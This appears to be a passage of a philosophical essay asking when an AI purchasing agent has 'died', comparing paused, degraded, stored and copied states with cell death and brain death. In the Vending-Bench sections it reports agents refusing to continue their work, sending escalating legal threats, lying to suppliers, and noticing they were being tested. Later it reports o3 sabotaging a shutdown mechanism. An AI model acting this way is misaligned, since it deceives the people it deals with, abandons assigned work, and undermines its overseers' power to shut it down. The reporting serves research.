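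The interpretation can change which action is best. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns a reward of 1. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that no percept arrives. The discount is $2^{-t}$, so each cycle counts half as much as the one before. If a missing percept means death, always taking the safe action is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}=1,$$

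and always taking the risky one is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If a missing percept instead means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst about whatever it cannot predict, then each unpredicted cycle counts as 1 rather than 0, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the risky action more valuable. Its value is $4/3$, which makes it the better choice. If 0 had been a possible reward, the worst case would have been a reward of 0 forever, and the two interpretations would have agreed. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

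A supplier who hears nothing from a paused agent may no longer be able to predict what it will do, but that does not mean the agent has ended.

### Whether there is a way back

The no-percept definition depends on what will happen to a system. Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024), in *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, define death by what could happen to it. They describe the state of a cell by the concentrations of its chemicals, which rise and fall as reactions take place. Certain controls, such as the activity of enzymes and the supply of nutrients, affect how fast the reactions go. The biologist first picks a set $X$ of reference states that are clearly living, such as steady growth. The controllable set $C(X)$ contains every state from which some use of the controls leads to one of the reference states, however long it takes. All other states are dead:

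$$D(X)=\mathbb{R}^N_{>0}\setminus C(X),$$

where $\mathbb{R}^N_{>0}$ is the set of all possible concentrations of the cell's $N$ chemicals.

Microbiologists use a similar test. They put cells on a plate of nutrients and count them as alive if they form a colony within a certain time. In Himeoka and colleagues' version, a cell has unlimited time on the plate and always finds the right controls if there are any. Spores and dormant cells therefore count as living if the reference state is growth. A dead cell may still be active, because the definition requires only that it cannot return to the reference state. Himeoka and colleagues say its metabolism could even be comparable to a living cell's.

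They demonstrate this with a small model of metabolism. The model cell uses ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, to take in and process food, and normally gets back more ATP than it used. It can settle into an active state, where it steadily gains ATP, or an inactive one, where it has almost no ATP left and cannot supply the amount needed at the start. In the inactive state, the cell still takes in food molecules but releases nearly all of them again. Himeoka and colleagues calculated that no adjustment of the enzymes can return the cell to the active state, at least if reactions change direction no more than four times on the way.

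Himeoka and colleagues' result depends on which controls they allow. Enzymes can speed up a reaction but cannot make it run the other way. In a footnote, they mention that if enzyme activities could be negative, which makes no physical sense, the cell could move from any state to any other, and one setting with negative activities would revive it. The inactive state, which is dead given the controls that cells have, would therefore count as living if a wider set were allowed.

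Himeoka and colleagues write only about cells, so applying their definition to the purchasing agent is an extension of their work. The reference state here is the intact agent at work, choosing purchases and revising its plans. The controls are harder to specify because different people can do different things to the system. The table compares what the system can do by itself when ordinary requests and stock reports come in, what the operator can do with the firm's machines and files, and what anyone with a complete, undamaged copy can do.

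| State | The system by itself | The operator | Anyone holding a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSED | No way back | Resume it | Run the copy |
| IDLE | Start on the next request | Send it a request | Run the copy |
| DEGRADED | No way back | Repair it, or load a backup from before the fault | Run the copy |
| PARTLY STOPPED | Restart the main process, if a subagent is able to | Restart the main process | Run the copy |
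| STORED | No way back | Load the backup | Load the backup elsewhere |
| ERASED | No way back | No way back | Nobody holds one |

If we count only the system's own controls, PAUSED and ERASED are both dead. If we count the operator's controls, only ERASED is certainly dead, and DEGRADED is dead if she can neither repair the fault nor find a good backup. DEGRADED also shows that a dead state can be active, since its script buys paper every night even though nothing in the system can restore its planning.

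The last column matters most to someone worried about what the system might do. Even if an operator deleted everything she had, a contractor with a forgotten copy could have an agent running by that evening, though whether it would be the same agent is a separate question.

The choice of reference state also matters. If the reference state only requires some system to be using the model to choose purchases, PARTLY STOPPED is already in it, because both subagents are doing that now. If it has to include the main process, the subagents may be unable to return to it by themselves, even though they are still working.

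The definition doesn't account for time, but the operator has to, so it would make sense for her to limit how long a return to agency may take or how much it may cost. Chance also matters. Himeoka and colleagues suggest that in a model with randomness, a cell could return from a dead state with some probability, so there would be no sharp line between life and death. There is likewise some probability that a colleague will resume a paused system by mistake.

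Gilmore would object that this makes a system's capacity depend on things outside it. Suppose two firms hold identical encrypted backups, but one firm has lost the key. Given each operator's controls, the backup without a key is dead and the other is living, even though the files are the same. Gilmore is right that both backups should get the same answer if the question is what sort of thing is on the disk. But an operator who asks whether the agent could act again is asking about the disk together with the people and machines around it, so the answer depends on whether she still has the key.

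### Cannot restart or will not restart

Stopping is irreversible if nobody can undo it and permanent if nobody ever will. DeGrazia (2021) points out this difference in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, so "irreversible vegetative state" would, he observes, be a more accurate name for what doctors call a permanent vegetative state. A paused system that nobody ever resumes has stopped permanently but not irreversibly.

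Doctors and philosophers have argued about this difference in the case of organ donation after circulatory death. With consent, doctors withdraw life support from a patient who is not going to recover. After the heart stops, they wait a few minutes, often two to five, and declare the patient dead. Surgeons then remove the organs. In the United States, the Uniform Determination of Death Act requires "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" unless the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. A few minutes after the heart stops, resuscitation might still restart the circulation in some patients, but nobody attempts it because the patient or the family has decided against it.

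Critics say that these patients have not yet met the legal standard, since someone could still reverse their condition. They add that if two patients were in exactly the same condition and a team was about to resuscitate one of them, it would be strange if only the other were dead. Gilmore's argument about his great-grandfather has the same form. Defenders of the practice reply that permanent cessation is enough, because the outcome is certain once the heart has stopped for long enough that it will not restart on its own and nobody is going to restart it. Doctors have also long declared people dead without first trying everything that might bring them back.

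The permanent standard works fairly well in a hospital because it requires predicting only what a few people will do over a few minutes. Without circulation, the body soon deteriorates so far that nobody could revive it, which makes the permanent loss irreversible too.

Nothing similar happens to the purchasing agent in STORED. With a little maintenance, its backup will be as good in ten years as it is today. Anyone who says the system has stopped permanently is therefore predicting that no one with access to the backup will ever use it, including people the firm has not hired yet. Suppose the directors vote never to restart the agent, then change their minds a year later. The agent had not stopped permanently when they voted, though everyone involved thought it had.

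For some purposes, a good prediction is enough. The finance department can close the agent's supplier accounts because nobody plans to use them, and reopen them if that changes. But the irreversible standard is better for deciding whether the agent in STORED could ever act again, because it depends on what people can do rather than what they currently intend. By that standard, the agent has not ended while someone can still load the backup. To end it, the directors can delete the backup or, if they encrypted it, destroy the only key.

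## Whether lost capacities or surviving processes should decide

When a donor's heart stops, the rest of the body soon stops too. DEGRADED is harder to judge because the system's planning has failed while its nightly script still works. Similarly, a ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working, and people have argued since the 1960s about whether such a patient is dead. The answer depends on whether we go by what the patient has lost or by what the body still does.

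### Beating hearts without brain function

In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* that doctors declare patients in such a coma dead. The patients had to show no reflexes, movement or response to painful stimuli, and no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity could confirm the result. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out extreme cold and sedatives, which can make a working brain look dead. The committee wanted to relieve families and hospitals of a heavy burden and to avoid disputes over organs for transplant, but it said little about why losing brain function should count as dying.

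The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most American states have adopted in some form, requires "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" for brain death. In the same year, James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert gave the argument for this standard that the Act lacked, in *On the Definition and Criterion of Death*. They defined death as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole, meaning the coordinated working of its organs. They thought that the brain did the coordinating, so a body on a ventilator whose whole brain had stopped was a collection of living organs rather than an organism.

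On this whole-brain view, the brain matters because it sustains a process, the coordination of the body. The argument would fail if bodies could stay coordinated without a working brain. The neurologist Alan Shewmon, who had once accepted brain death, argued that they can. His *Chronic "Brain Death"* (1998) identified about 175 cases of bodies that survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. Of the 56 cases with enough information to analyse, half survived for more than a month, almost a third for more than two months, seven for more than six months, and four for more than a year. The longest survivor was a boy who had caught meningitis at the age of four, and his body was still functioning after fourteen and a half years. Bodies in this condition have healed wounds, fought off infections and grown, and some pregnant women have carried a fetus for weeks. Doctors usually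 withdraw ventilation soon after the diagnosis, so the cases show that long survival is possible but not how common it would be.

Some critics doubted that doctors had diagnosed all these patients correctly. Others said that the ventilator and the nurses were doing the coordinating. Shewmon replied that people with spinal cord injuries high in the neck may also need a ventilator, and their brains have lost most control over the body, but nobody thinks of those bodies as collections of organs.

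In 2008, the US President's Council on Bioethics largely conceded that a body can stay integrated after brain death. Most of its members still defended treating brain death as death, with the new argument that a living organism must preserve itself by interacting with its surroundings to get what it needs. They took consciousness and the drive to breathe as signs of this. The argument is only partly convincing, because a body without brain function still absorbs food, and takes up oxygen once a ventilator has moved air into the lungs.

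Defenders of the higher-brain view can accept all of Shewmon's evidence, because their view never depended on coordination. Robert Veatch argued from the 1970s that human beings die when they irreversibly lose the capacity for consciousness, even if the body still breathes without help. This implies that some breathing patients are dead, though hardly anyone would be willing to bury them. Jeff McMahan avoids this result in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) by distinguishing the person from the organism. In his view, each of us is an embodied mind, so we cease to exist when the brain can no longer support consciousness, but the organism stays alive until it stops functioning as a whole.

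Some patients who meet every bedside criterion for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, which helps control the body's water balance through hormones, so strictly speaking they have not lost "all functions". The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Act, tried to revise it but paused in September 2023 because its drafting committee could not agree, leaving the 1981 wording in place. A month later, the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies published a guideline that lets doctors declare brain death even if the hypothalamus is still releasing hormones, so in practice doctors already disregard one surviving process.

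### The two arguments applied to the reorder script

The argument from capacities is that the system is no longer an agent because it has lost the abilities that made it one, and any remaining activity belongs to its parts. The argument from processes is that the work is still going on in an organised way, so whatever was doing it must still be there, however damaged.

The strength of the argument from capacities depends on which abilities it lists. Veatch and Bernat disagreed about which brain functions mattered, and the accounts of agency similarly differ on whether the fault in DEGRADED ended the agent or only weakened it.

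The claim that the script's activity belongs to the script is more secure. A clerk could write the same script in an afternoon, and it would place the same orders, but nobody would take it for an agent. Showing that the script manages the stock well would not help. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents each ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with a shared warehouse, three-day deliveries and a cost for every restocking visit. Four of the five did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules, so if good results were a sign of agency, those rules would have more of it than most of the models.

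The argument from processes starts from the fact that the script is still carrying out the agent's plan, with the firm's money, and for the purpose the agent had when it wrote the script. But plans often outlast the people who made them. If a woman sets up a monthly payment to a charity and then dies, the bank will keep carrying out her plan with her money until somebody tells it to stop, and nobody thinks the payments show that she is alive.

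Shewmon has a better argument than this because he doesn't rely on a single process. In the bodies he describes, many processes adjust to one another. A defender of the argument from processes can therefore limit it to suitably connected processes.

### Which surviving processes count

One possible restriction is to count a process only if it is integrated with others, so that changing one changes the rest. An engineer can test this in DEGRADED. She can double the script's minimum level for paper and see whether the model's answers change, then ask the model how much paper to buy and see whether the script's next order changes. Neither will affect the other unless somebody passes the information along. The script is well connected to the stockroom and the suppliers but not to the rest of the system, so under this restriction it would not count.

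However, suppose the agent had left three scripts behind. The first reorders stock, the second pays invoices, and the third lowers the minimum stock levels when the payment account runs low. These scripts respond to one another and could keep the firm supplied for years, so they meet the condition. But they are ordinary office software, and it would be odd if the system were still an agent because three scripts survived the fault instead of one. Integration shows that a whole of some kind remains, but that whole may not be an agent. McMahan would treat Shewmon's cases in much the same way, since he takes an integrated body to show that an organism remains, but not that a person does.

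Another possible restriction is to count a process only if it can still be redirected towards the goal. Suppose the firm stops using paper. In DEGRADED, the script will keep buying paper until the operator edits the list. But then the operator is the one adapting, as with the penalty on orders, so the redirection has to come from within the system.

Himeoka and colleagues call a cell dead if no available control can return it to a reference state. They accept that "dying" would be a natural word for a cell that is still active but cannot return. They use "dead" anyway because whether such a cell is changing at a given moment depends on how the controls are set, so their framework gives them no way to distinguish dying cells from dead ones. "Dying" would suit the script even less, since the script isn't running down and will keep buying paper for as long as the money lasts.

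People also do things they cannot redirect and are still agents, but such behavior on its own is very weak evidence of agency. A man who has locked his front door every night for thirty years may lock it out of habit on the night he meant to leave it open for his daughter. We know he is still an agent because he gets up to unlock it.

To redirect a process from within, a system has to notice that the old plan no longer serves the goal, then change the plan. Both are capacities, so if we require that the system be able to redirect the process, the argument from processes depends on the argument from capacities. A surviving process is then evidence of agency only if it is an exercise of some surviving ability. A fresh comparison of two quotes by the model may meet this condition, but the script's orders do not.

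### When one level ends and another continues

Asking whether "it" has ended can be misleading when a thing has several levels of organisation. The ecologist Gerard Jagers op Akkerhuis offers a definition of death that allows for this in a chapter of *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), edited by Vidal. He ranks things by their closures, which are circular patterns that join the end of a process or structure to its beginning and so make a unit out of smaller parts.

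A cell has two closures. Its enzymes help produce one another in a closed cycle of reactions, and a membrane encloses the whole set. In a multicellular organism, the cells stick together and depend on repeated interactions with one another. An animal with a brain has a further closure, a network of neurons with an interface through which the animal senses and moves.

In this scheme, an organism dies when it loses its closure through irreversible deterioration. Jagers op Akkerhuis requires deterioration because some healthy organisms also lose a closure, as when an embryo passes from one level of organisation to the next. A stop in activity is not enough for death either. He compares an anaesthetised brain, whose neurons have stopped passing signals but keep their structure, with a seed or a frozen organism.

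When an organism dies, what remains belongs to the next level down. If an animal's brain fails first, the animal has died as a creature with a brain, but its body may continue as a multicellular unit for as long as it gets medical care. If the care ends, the body also loses the closure that made it a multicellular unit, and its cells then die at different rates. Some may never die, since laboratories are still growing descendants of cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervix decades after her death. On this account, a body whose brain has failed can still be integrated, as Shewmon argues, even though something has died, as his opponents argue.

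Jagers op Akkerhuis writes about living things, although he expects artificial neural networks could one day qualify as life. If we extend his idea to the purchasing agent, we find two circles. In the smaller one, low stock leads to an order, the order raises the stock, and the script checks the new level the next night. In the larger one, the results of past orders reach the model, which revises its plans and, when necessary, the script. The fault in DEGRADED broke the larger circle and left the smaller one intact, which helps explain why both "it has stopped" and "it is still going" sound right.

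Jagers op Akkerhuis's treatment of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, also fits the script. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, but over many generations they lost more than 90% of their control over their own chemistry to the host cell. He therefore counts them as parts of a cell rather than organisms, however active they are. The script relied on the agent for every change to its rules, so it never had any control to lose.

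This extension has two difficulties. A body is made of cells, which came first, but the purchasing agent is not made of scripts. The agent produced the script, as a spider produces a web, so the system has not really fallen back to an earlier level. The definition also requires irreversible deterioration, so if an engineer can repair the planning, the agent has lost the closure that made it an agent but has not died.

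The answer also depends on which closure defines the system. Jagers op Akkerhuis always uses the highest one, which gives a clear answer, but Bernat would object that this choice is what is in dispute. In the same volume, the ecologist Rob Hengeveld argues that definitions of life are unnecessary and can even harm understanding. The operator may feel the same way about definitions of agency. She can describe DEGRADED accurately by reporting which circular process has broken down and which is still running.

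### Derailed agents in a vending business

Real agents have lost track of their task while doing work much like the purchasing agent's. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language-model agents by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, and direct a subagent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. At each call, the model receives the latest 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of the record, and it can also keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, scored by the value of its cash and stock at the end.

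Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, while a person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's lowest score was $476, and it sold nothing in at least one run. Every model had runs that derailed. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales after 102 days and Claude 3.5 Haiku after eight days.

The failures usually began on the morning of a delivery date given in a supplier's email, when the agent acted as though the goods had already arrived. It told the subagent to stock them and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. Checking again that evening would have been enough, but many agents did something else instead.

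| Run | What went wrong | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortest run | It treated the business as closed and the daily fee as theft | Emails to executives and the FBI, then refusals to go on |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | It checked the stock once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money | Daily emails with legal threats, whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second |
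| o3-mini, worst run | It wrote out its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not carry out | Text announcing the next action, for about 1,300 messages |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | It wrote that the business had failed | Complaints and stories, then some sales |

Sonnet and Haiku kept calling tools long after the calls had stopped helping the business. Someone counting emails would have thought Haiku's agent was working hard. In another test, Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, but its sales did not rise. The agent seemed to get stuck in loops, calling a tool only to wait for the next day.

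These runs are almost the reverse of DEGRADED, where sensible activity continues after the ability behind it has gone. In the vending business, the agents stopped acting sensibly although nobody had damaged anything. Sonnet's best and worst runs used the same weights, tools and kind of harness. Running out of memory doesn't by itself explain the failures either, since Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, and across nine models the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

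The Gemini run shows that an agent can recover from a long derailment. At message 245, the agent wrote that its business had failed and that it could no longer continue. Hundreds of messages later, it began to write in the third person about an agent that reluctantly checks its inbox. At message 1081, it noticed the date on an email it had already seen and worked out that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then had the subagent fill the machine and made some sales. Nobody had repaired it or told it anything new. Its ability to work out what had happened was presumably there all along, so it would have been wrong to declare that ability lost at message 1000.

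A critic might answer that an ability matters little if it fails to appear for more than 800 messages, even though the harness kept reminding the agent to continue its mission and use its tools. If being able to act means acting when prompted, the agent repeatedly failed that test. It may help to distinguish the model from the instance. The model could still run a vending machine, as a new run would probably have shown, but this instance, whose context was full of its own despairing messages, could perhaps have done so only if something broke the pattern. Whether clearing that context would remove an obstacle or replace the agent depends on whether we count the context as part of the agent.

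Backlund and Petersson describe recovery as rare but do not give a rate, and five runs per model are too few to estimate one. If all five runs of a model derailed and none recovered, its chance of recovering from a derailment could still be as high as 45%, since at that rate all five would fail to recover about one time in twenty. An operator who watches a single derailed agent for an afternoon has even less evidence about whether it will recover.

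The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best recent ones do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from the same company, runs for a simulated year, with suppliers that overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. The top models generally used tools at a steady rate all year and showed no signs of degradation. Even the leading average was far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

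Grok 4.3 averaged $35, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so it lost most of the money it started with. But a low score can have causes other than lost ability. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after working out that it was in a test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices. The agent could evidently understand its situation and adjust to it, and part of its poor result came from doing so.

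The operator can distinguish a derailed agent from a damaged one by starting a new instance from the same weights and giving it the same task. If the new instance succeeds, the fault probably lies in the old one's context. In DEGRADED, every new instance would fail to plan, because the fault is in something they all share. The operator should try several instances, since Sonnet sometimes succeeded and sometimes collapsed under identical conditions, and a single success would not prove much.

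### Spending without an agent

The script's orders are a strong reason to intervene, even though they are only weak evidence that the system is still an agent. In the earlier example of a £96 penalty on every order, the script cost the firm £1,920 a year more than necessary. The firm loses the same amount whether the orders come from an agent, what is left of one, or a clerk's spreadsheet, so the operator would be making an expensive mistake if she decided she could go home because no agent was left.

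Sonnet's shortest run contains a smaller version of the same problem. The agent declared its business closed, but the $2 daily fee continued because the agent had no power to close the business. The automatic charge has no agency, but it would have emptied the original $500 account in 250 days.

A system that is clearly still an agent may also need to be stopped. GPT-6 Sol came second to GPT-6 Astra in the vending business, with an average of $14,428. Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Its planning was not degraded, and a firm using it would have more to worry about than the owner of a script that buys too much paper.

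Declaring a patient dead allows hospital staff to end treatment and, with consent, to remove organs, so the exact criterion for death matters a great deal. The operator, by contrast, doesn't need to settle whether DEGRADED contains an agent before she takes the script off the schedule. The answer may affect how she does it, since she can give new instructions to a system that still takes them in, but she has to edit or disable a script.

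Someone worried about harming the system could stop the script without worry. They might hesitate to stop a derailed agent that has done nothing useful for 800 messages, because if its abilities are intact, so is any moral importance they have.

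## Copies, backups and other differences from living things

Tardigrades, organ donors and bodies on ventilators each resemble the purchasing agent in some way, but unlike them, the agent continues to exist without doing anything to maintain itself, and its parts can fail separately. Anyone with access can also copy it exactly, and it need not be in one place. Each of these differences weakens an argument that works well for organisms.

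### Existing without effort

An organism has to keep working to keep existing. A cell takes in food, repairs its membrane and replaces its proteins, and if it stops for long in ordinary conditions, it falls apart. So a biologist who finds that all this work has stopped has good reason to think the cell is dead or soon will be. The same inference fails for software, because idleness does not damage the weights in STORED and running them would not repair them.

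This weakens any argument that inactivity means the agent is ending. It also makes it hard to apply two formal accounts of what keeps a system in existence.

McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, call the range of states within which a cell stays alive its viability region. A cell that leaves this region dies. The idea goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, who held that an organism lives only while certain essential variables stay within bounds. For a cell, one such variable might be its supply of ATP.

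A cell can be inside the region of states in which it is alive and still be on course to die. After an injury, it may start to return to its healthy state but cross the edge of the region on the way, which is why cells sometimes recover from moderate DNA damage and sometimes don't. McShaffrey and colleagues call a state asymptotically viable if a cell that starts there will stay alive indefinitely, and transiently viable if it will eventually die. To separate the two, they look for a point where a cell's path touches the edge without crossing it and the cell then survives. They trace that path backwards in time to find the border between the two kinds of state.

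They also distinguish limits that a modeller imposes from limits that a cell generates itself. In one computer model, an *E. coli* bacterium dies when a hole in its wall grows past a certain size, because the modellers wrote that rule. A real cell's limits come from the network of processes that continually rebuild it.

An engineer could try to draw a viability region for the purchasing agent, using free memory, disk space and electrical power as the essential variables. But the firm's staff determine what happens at each limit. If the disk fills up, somebody deletes old logs and restarts the system. The agent does nothing to rebuild itself, so it doesn't generate its own limits as a cell does, and the engineer has to choose where to draw the region's edge. McShaffrey and colleagues acknowledge that biologists often have to choose too. Biologists disagree, for example, about when a cell is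 dead during necrosis, a process of swelling and collapse. But they can treat their choices as approximations to limits that the cell really has.

McShaffrey and colleagues' clearest example of self-generated limits comes from software. In Conway's Game of Life, the squares of a computer grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern that keeps re-forming itself as it moves across the grid. Researchers have worked out which surroundings let it re-form and which make it disintegrate, so nobody has to decide when a glider has ended. The purchasing agent has no such boundary because people maintain it, not because it is software, and an agent that had to keep itself running might have one.

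### Information that helps a system last

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) ask how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it continue to exist. They compare what happens to the system normally with what would happen if someone scrambled that information.

A rock lasts equally well in any field, so scrambling makes almost no difference to it. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, but any warm sea under cool air will provide it. But if a bird has hidden food for the winter and someone moves it to another forest, its memory of the hiding places is useless and it is more likely to starve.

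To measure the difference, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a system's viability as its negative entropy,

$$V(p)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$. Viability is 0 if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it falls as the probability spreads over more states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a bacterium that is likely to stay alive must have low entropy. The value of the information is

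$$\Delta V=V(p_\tau)-V(\hat p_\tau),$$

where $p_\tau$ gives the probabilities after a time $\tau$ and $\hat p_\tau$ gives them after the same time with the information scrambled.

Suppose the bird's food is in one of two places, and the bird will certainly survive if it remembers which. If its memory is scrambled, it has an even chance of starving. For simplicity, assume there is one living state and eight equally likely dead ones. The viability is then 0 with the memory and $-2.5$ without it, so the memory is worth 2.5 bits. If the bird also knew a thousand other bits about the forest that didn't affect its survival, Kolchinsky and Wolpert would count only the one bit about the food as meaningful.

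An engineer could scramble the purchasing agent's information by swapping its notes with those of another firm's agent. The agent would then misjudge prices and write to suppliers that had never heard of the firm. But the servers would run for just as long, so the notes have no value by this measure. The agent needs its notes to do its job, as the bird needs its memory, but its survival, much like the hurricane's, doesn't depend on that information.

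The measure also gives deleted systems a strangely high score. If the operator overwrites a disk with zeros, its contents are certain to be in one particular state, so their viability is 0, the highest possible value and the same as an intact backup's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a viable state, or without remaining the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

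As an alternative, they consider the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states. Suppose the viable states are all those in which the purchasing agent is running, and the firm reviews the agent once a year, keeping it with probability 0.95 if it has bought well and 0.2 if it has bought badly. If good notes lead to good buying and scrambled notes to bad buying, the value of the notes is 0.75, the difference between those probabilities. If the firm never reviews the agent, their value is zero. The agent and its notes are the same in both cases, so the change in value comes entirely from the firm's policy.

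Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses how to measure viability. They defend this choice as less arbitrary than choosing a goal for the system, because almost any goal requires the system to exist. The purchasing agent must also exist to pursue its goal, but somebody else keeps it running.

### Parts that fail one at a time

In an animal, failure spreads from one organ to others. If the heart stops, the brain runs out of oxygen within minutes, and the other organs then fail too. A doctor can therefore learn a lot about the whole body from one sign, such as the pulse.

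Even among living things, one failure does not always lead to another. McShaffrey and colleagues model interacting cells, with each living cell contributing its own essential variables. When a cell dies, the model drops its variables and the surviving cells continue from their current states. In a two-cell example, after one cell dies, the other either recovers or dies, depending on its state when the first died.

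Software failures can spread too. If the model server crashes, for example, everything that calls it stops. But the crash doesn't necessarily damage the other parts, which can work as before once the server is back. An engineer can also remove the notes, the nightly script or a single subagent without changing the remaining parts.

This weakens arguments that treat the loss of one vital function as the end of the whole. Bernat and his co-authors chose the brain because they thought it coordinated everything else. In the purchasing agent, the model comes closest to that role, but the script can place orders without it. A working part is also weaker evidence about the rest of the system than in a living body. A patient's pulse shows that the heart is beating, but an order from the script is no evidence that the model can plan.

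### Exact copies on many machines

A rose cutting has the same genes as the original plant but a different history after it is cut, and identical twins do not share memories. An exact copy of the purchasing agent, however, includes everything the agent has recorded.

Suppose the backup in STORED contains an unfinished order for twelve desks, and the operator accidentally loads it on two machines. Both agents complete the order, and twenty-four desks arrive. Each has an equally good claim to be the agent that the operator turned off. They cannot both be that agent, because they would then be a single agent rather than two.

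When a system running on one machine is copied to a second, it would be arbitrary to choose one of the two as the original. It would also be odd to say that neither is, since the first machine would then stop running the original as soon as somebody loaded the copy on the second. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that in such cases there were two individuals all along, who shared everything up to the split. Derek Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival, and one earlier person can be psychologically continuous with two later ones.

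These cases weaken the argument that ending a running agent is a loss comparable to death. If the operator ends one of the copies a second after loading it, almost nothing is lost. But after a month, each copy has dealt with different suppliers, and ending one destroys whatever only that copy recorded.

Whether a copy is a good substitute may also depend on the agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does it. If the purchasing agent's goal is for the firm to have desks, it makes no difference which copy buys them, but if its goal is to buy the desks itself, it competes with its copies.

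Arbel and colleagues see signs of concern for copies in experiments that Palisade Research published in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown of "the machine" rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This is weak evidence about copies, because the warning about never running again could have caused the increase by itself.

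An organism is largely located where its body is, but an AI system may have no definite location, since one conversation can move between servers. *Where is the Mind?* points out that if we were talking to the hardware, such a conversation would involve several individuals taking turns. Switching off one machine therefore need not end the agent, because the next request can go to another. A machine that is still running also doesn't show that the agent survives, since it may be handling someone else's requests.

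### Spores, colonies and patients

Some living things resemble software more than the usual examples do. Spores have almost no metabolism, and McShaffrey and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether they are still viable. A honeybee colony has members spread over several kilometres. It continually replaces its workers and survives the loss of many of them. Patients on dialysis or ventilators depend on machines and staff, but nobody thinks this makes it arbitrary whether they are alive.

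The comparison with patients matters most because it shows that something can depend on others and still have limits of its own. A dialysis machine cleans a patient's blood, which the patient's cells then use to maintain themselves. The purchasing agent does nothing comparable with the electricity it gets. The comparison would be much better if the agent repaired its own files and replaced its own failing servers.

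Spores also age. DNA damage builds up while they are dormant, and too much of it stops them from ever reviving. McShaffrey and colleagues report a suggestion that dormant yeast cells die when they lose the ability to express their genes. A stored file can become corrupted too, but a technician with a second copy can correct every error.

These cases make the differences between living things and AI systems smaller in maintenance, separable parts and location, but none involves exact copying. Nobody can rebuild an animal and its memories from a record, while rebuilding the purchasing agent that way is an ordinary means of recovering from a crash.

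### Which thing has ended

If the operator ends one process but keeps the weights, that running instance ends but the model remains. Whether this ends the agent depends on whether the agent is the instance or the model.

The model itself is an unlikely candidate, because the agent's orders change when it learns something new, while the weights stay the same.

*Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance, a running use of the model that does not depend on any particular hardware. Similarly, an online shopping basket remains the same basket even if different servers handle it. This view has difficulty with conversations that involve several models, as when a service sends easy questions to a standard model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Chalmers favours the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. He describes what we talk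 to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

Suppose the firm installs a new model over the weekend but keeps the agent's context and notes. The desk supplier may notice no difference. On Chalmers's view, the same agent can be back at work on Monday. *Where is the Mind?* still favors identifying the agent with the virtual instance in this case, which implies that a new agent has taken over the old one's context and notes.

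*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) focuses on the character that a user meets, and treats the model as an engine that simulates it. The paper argues that a character can be psychologically continuous even if several models produce it. The test is whether real psychological patterns make the character's behaviour predictable, much as in Dennett's account of agents. By this test, a thread can continue after the character has ended. For example, the new model might read the old notes about reliable suppliers but always buy from the cheapest one.

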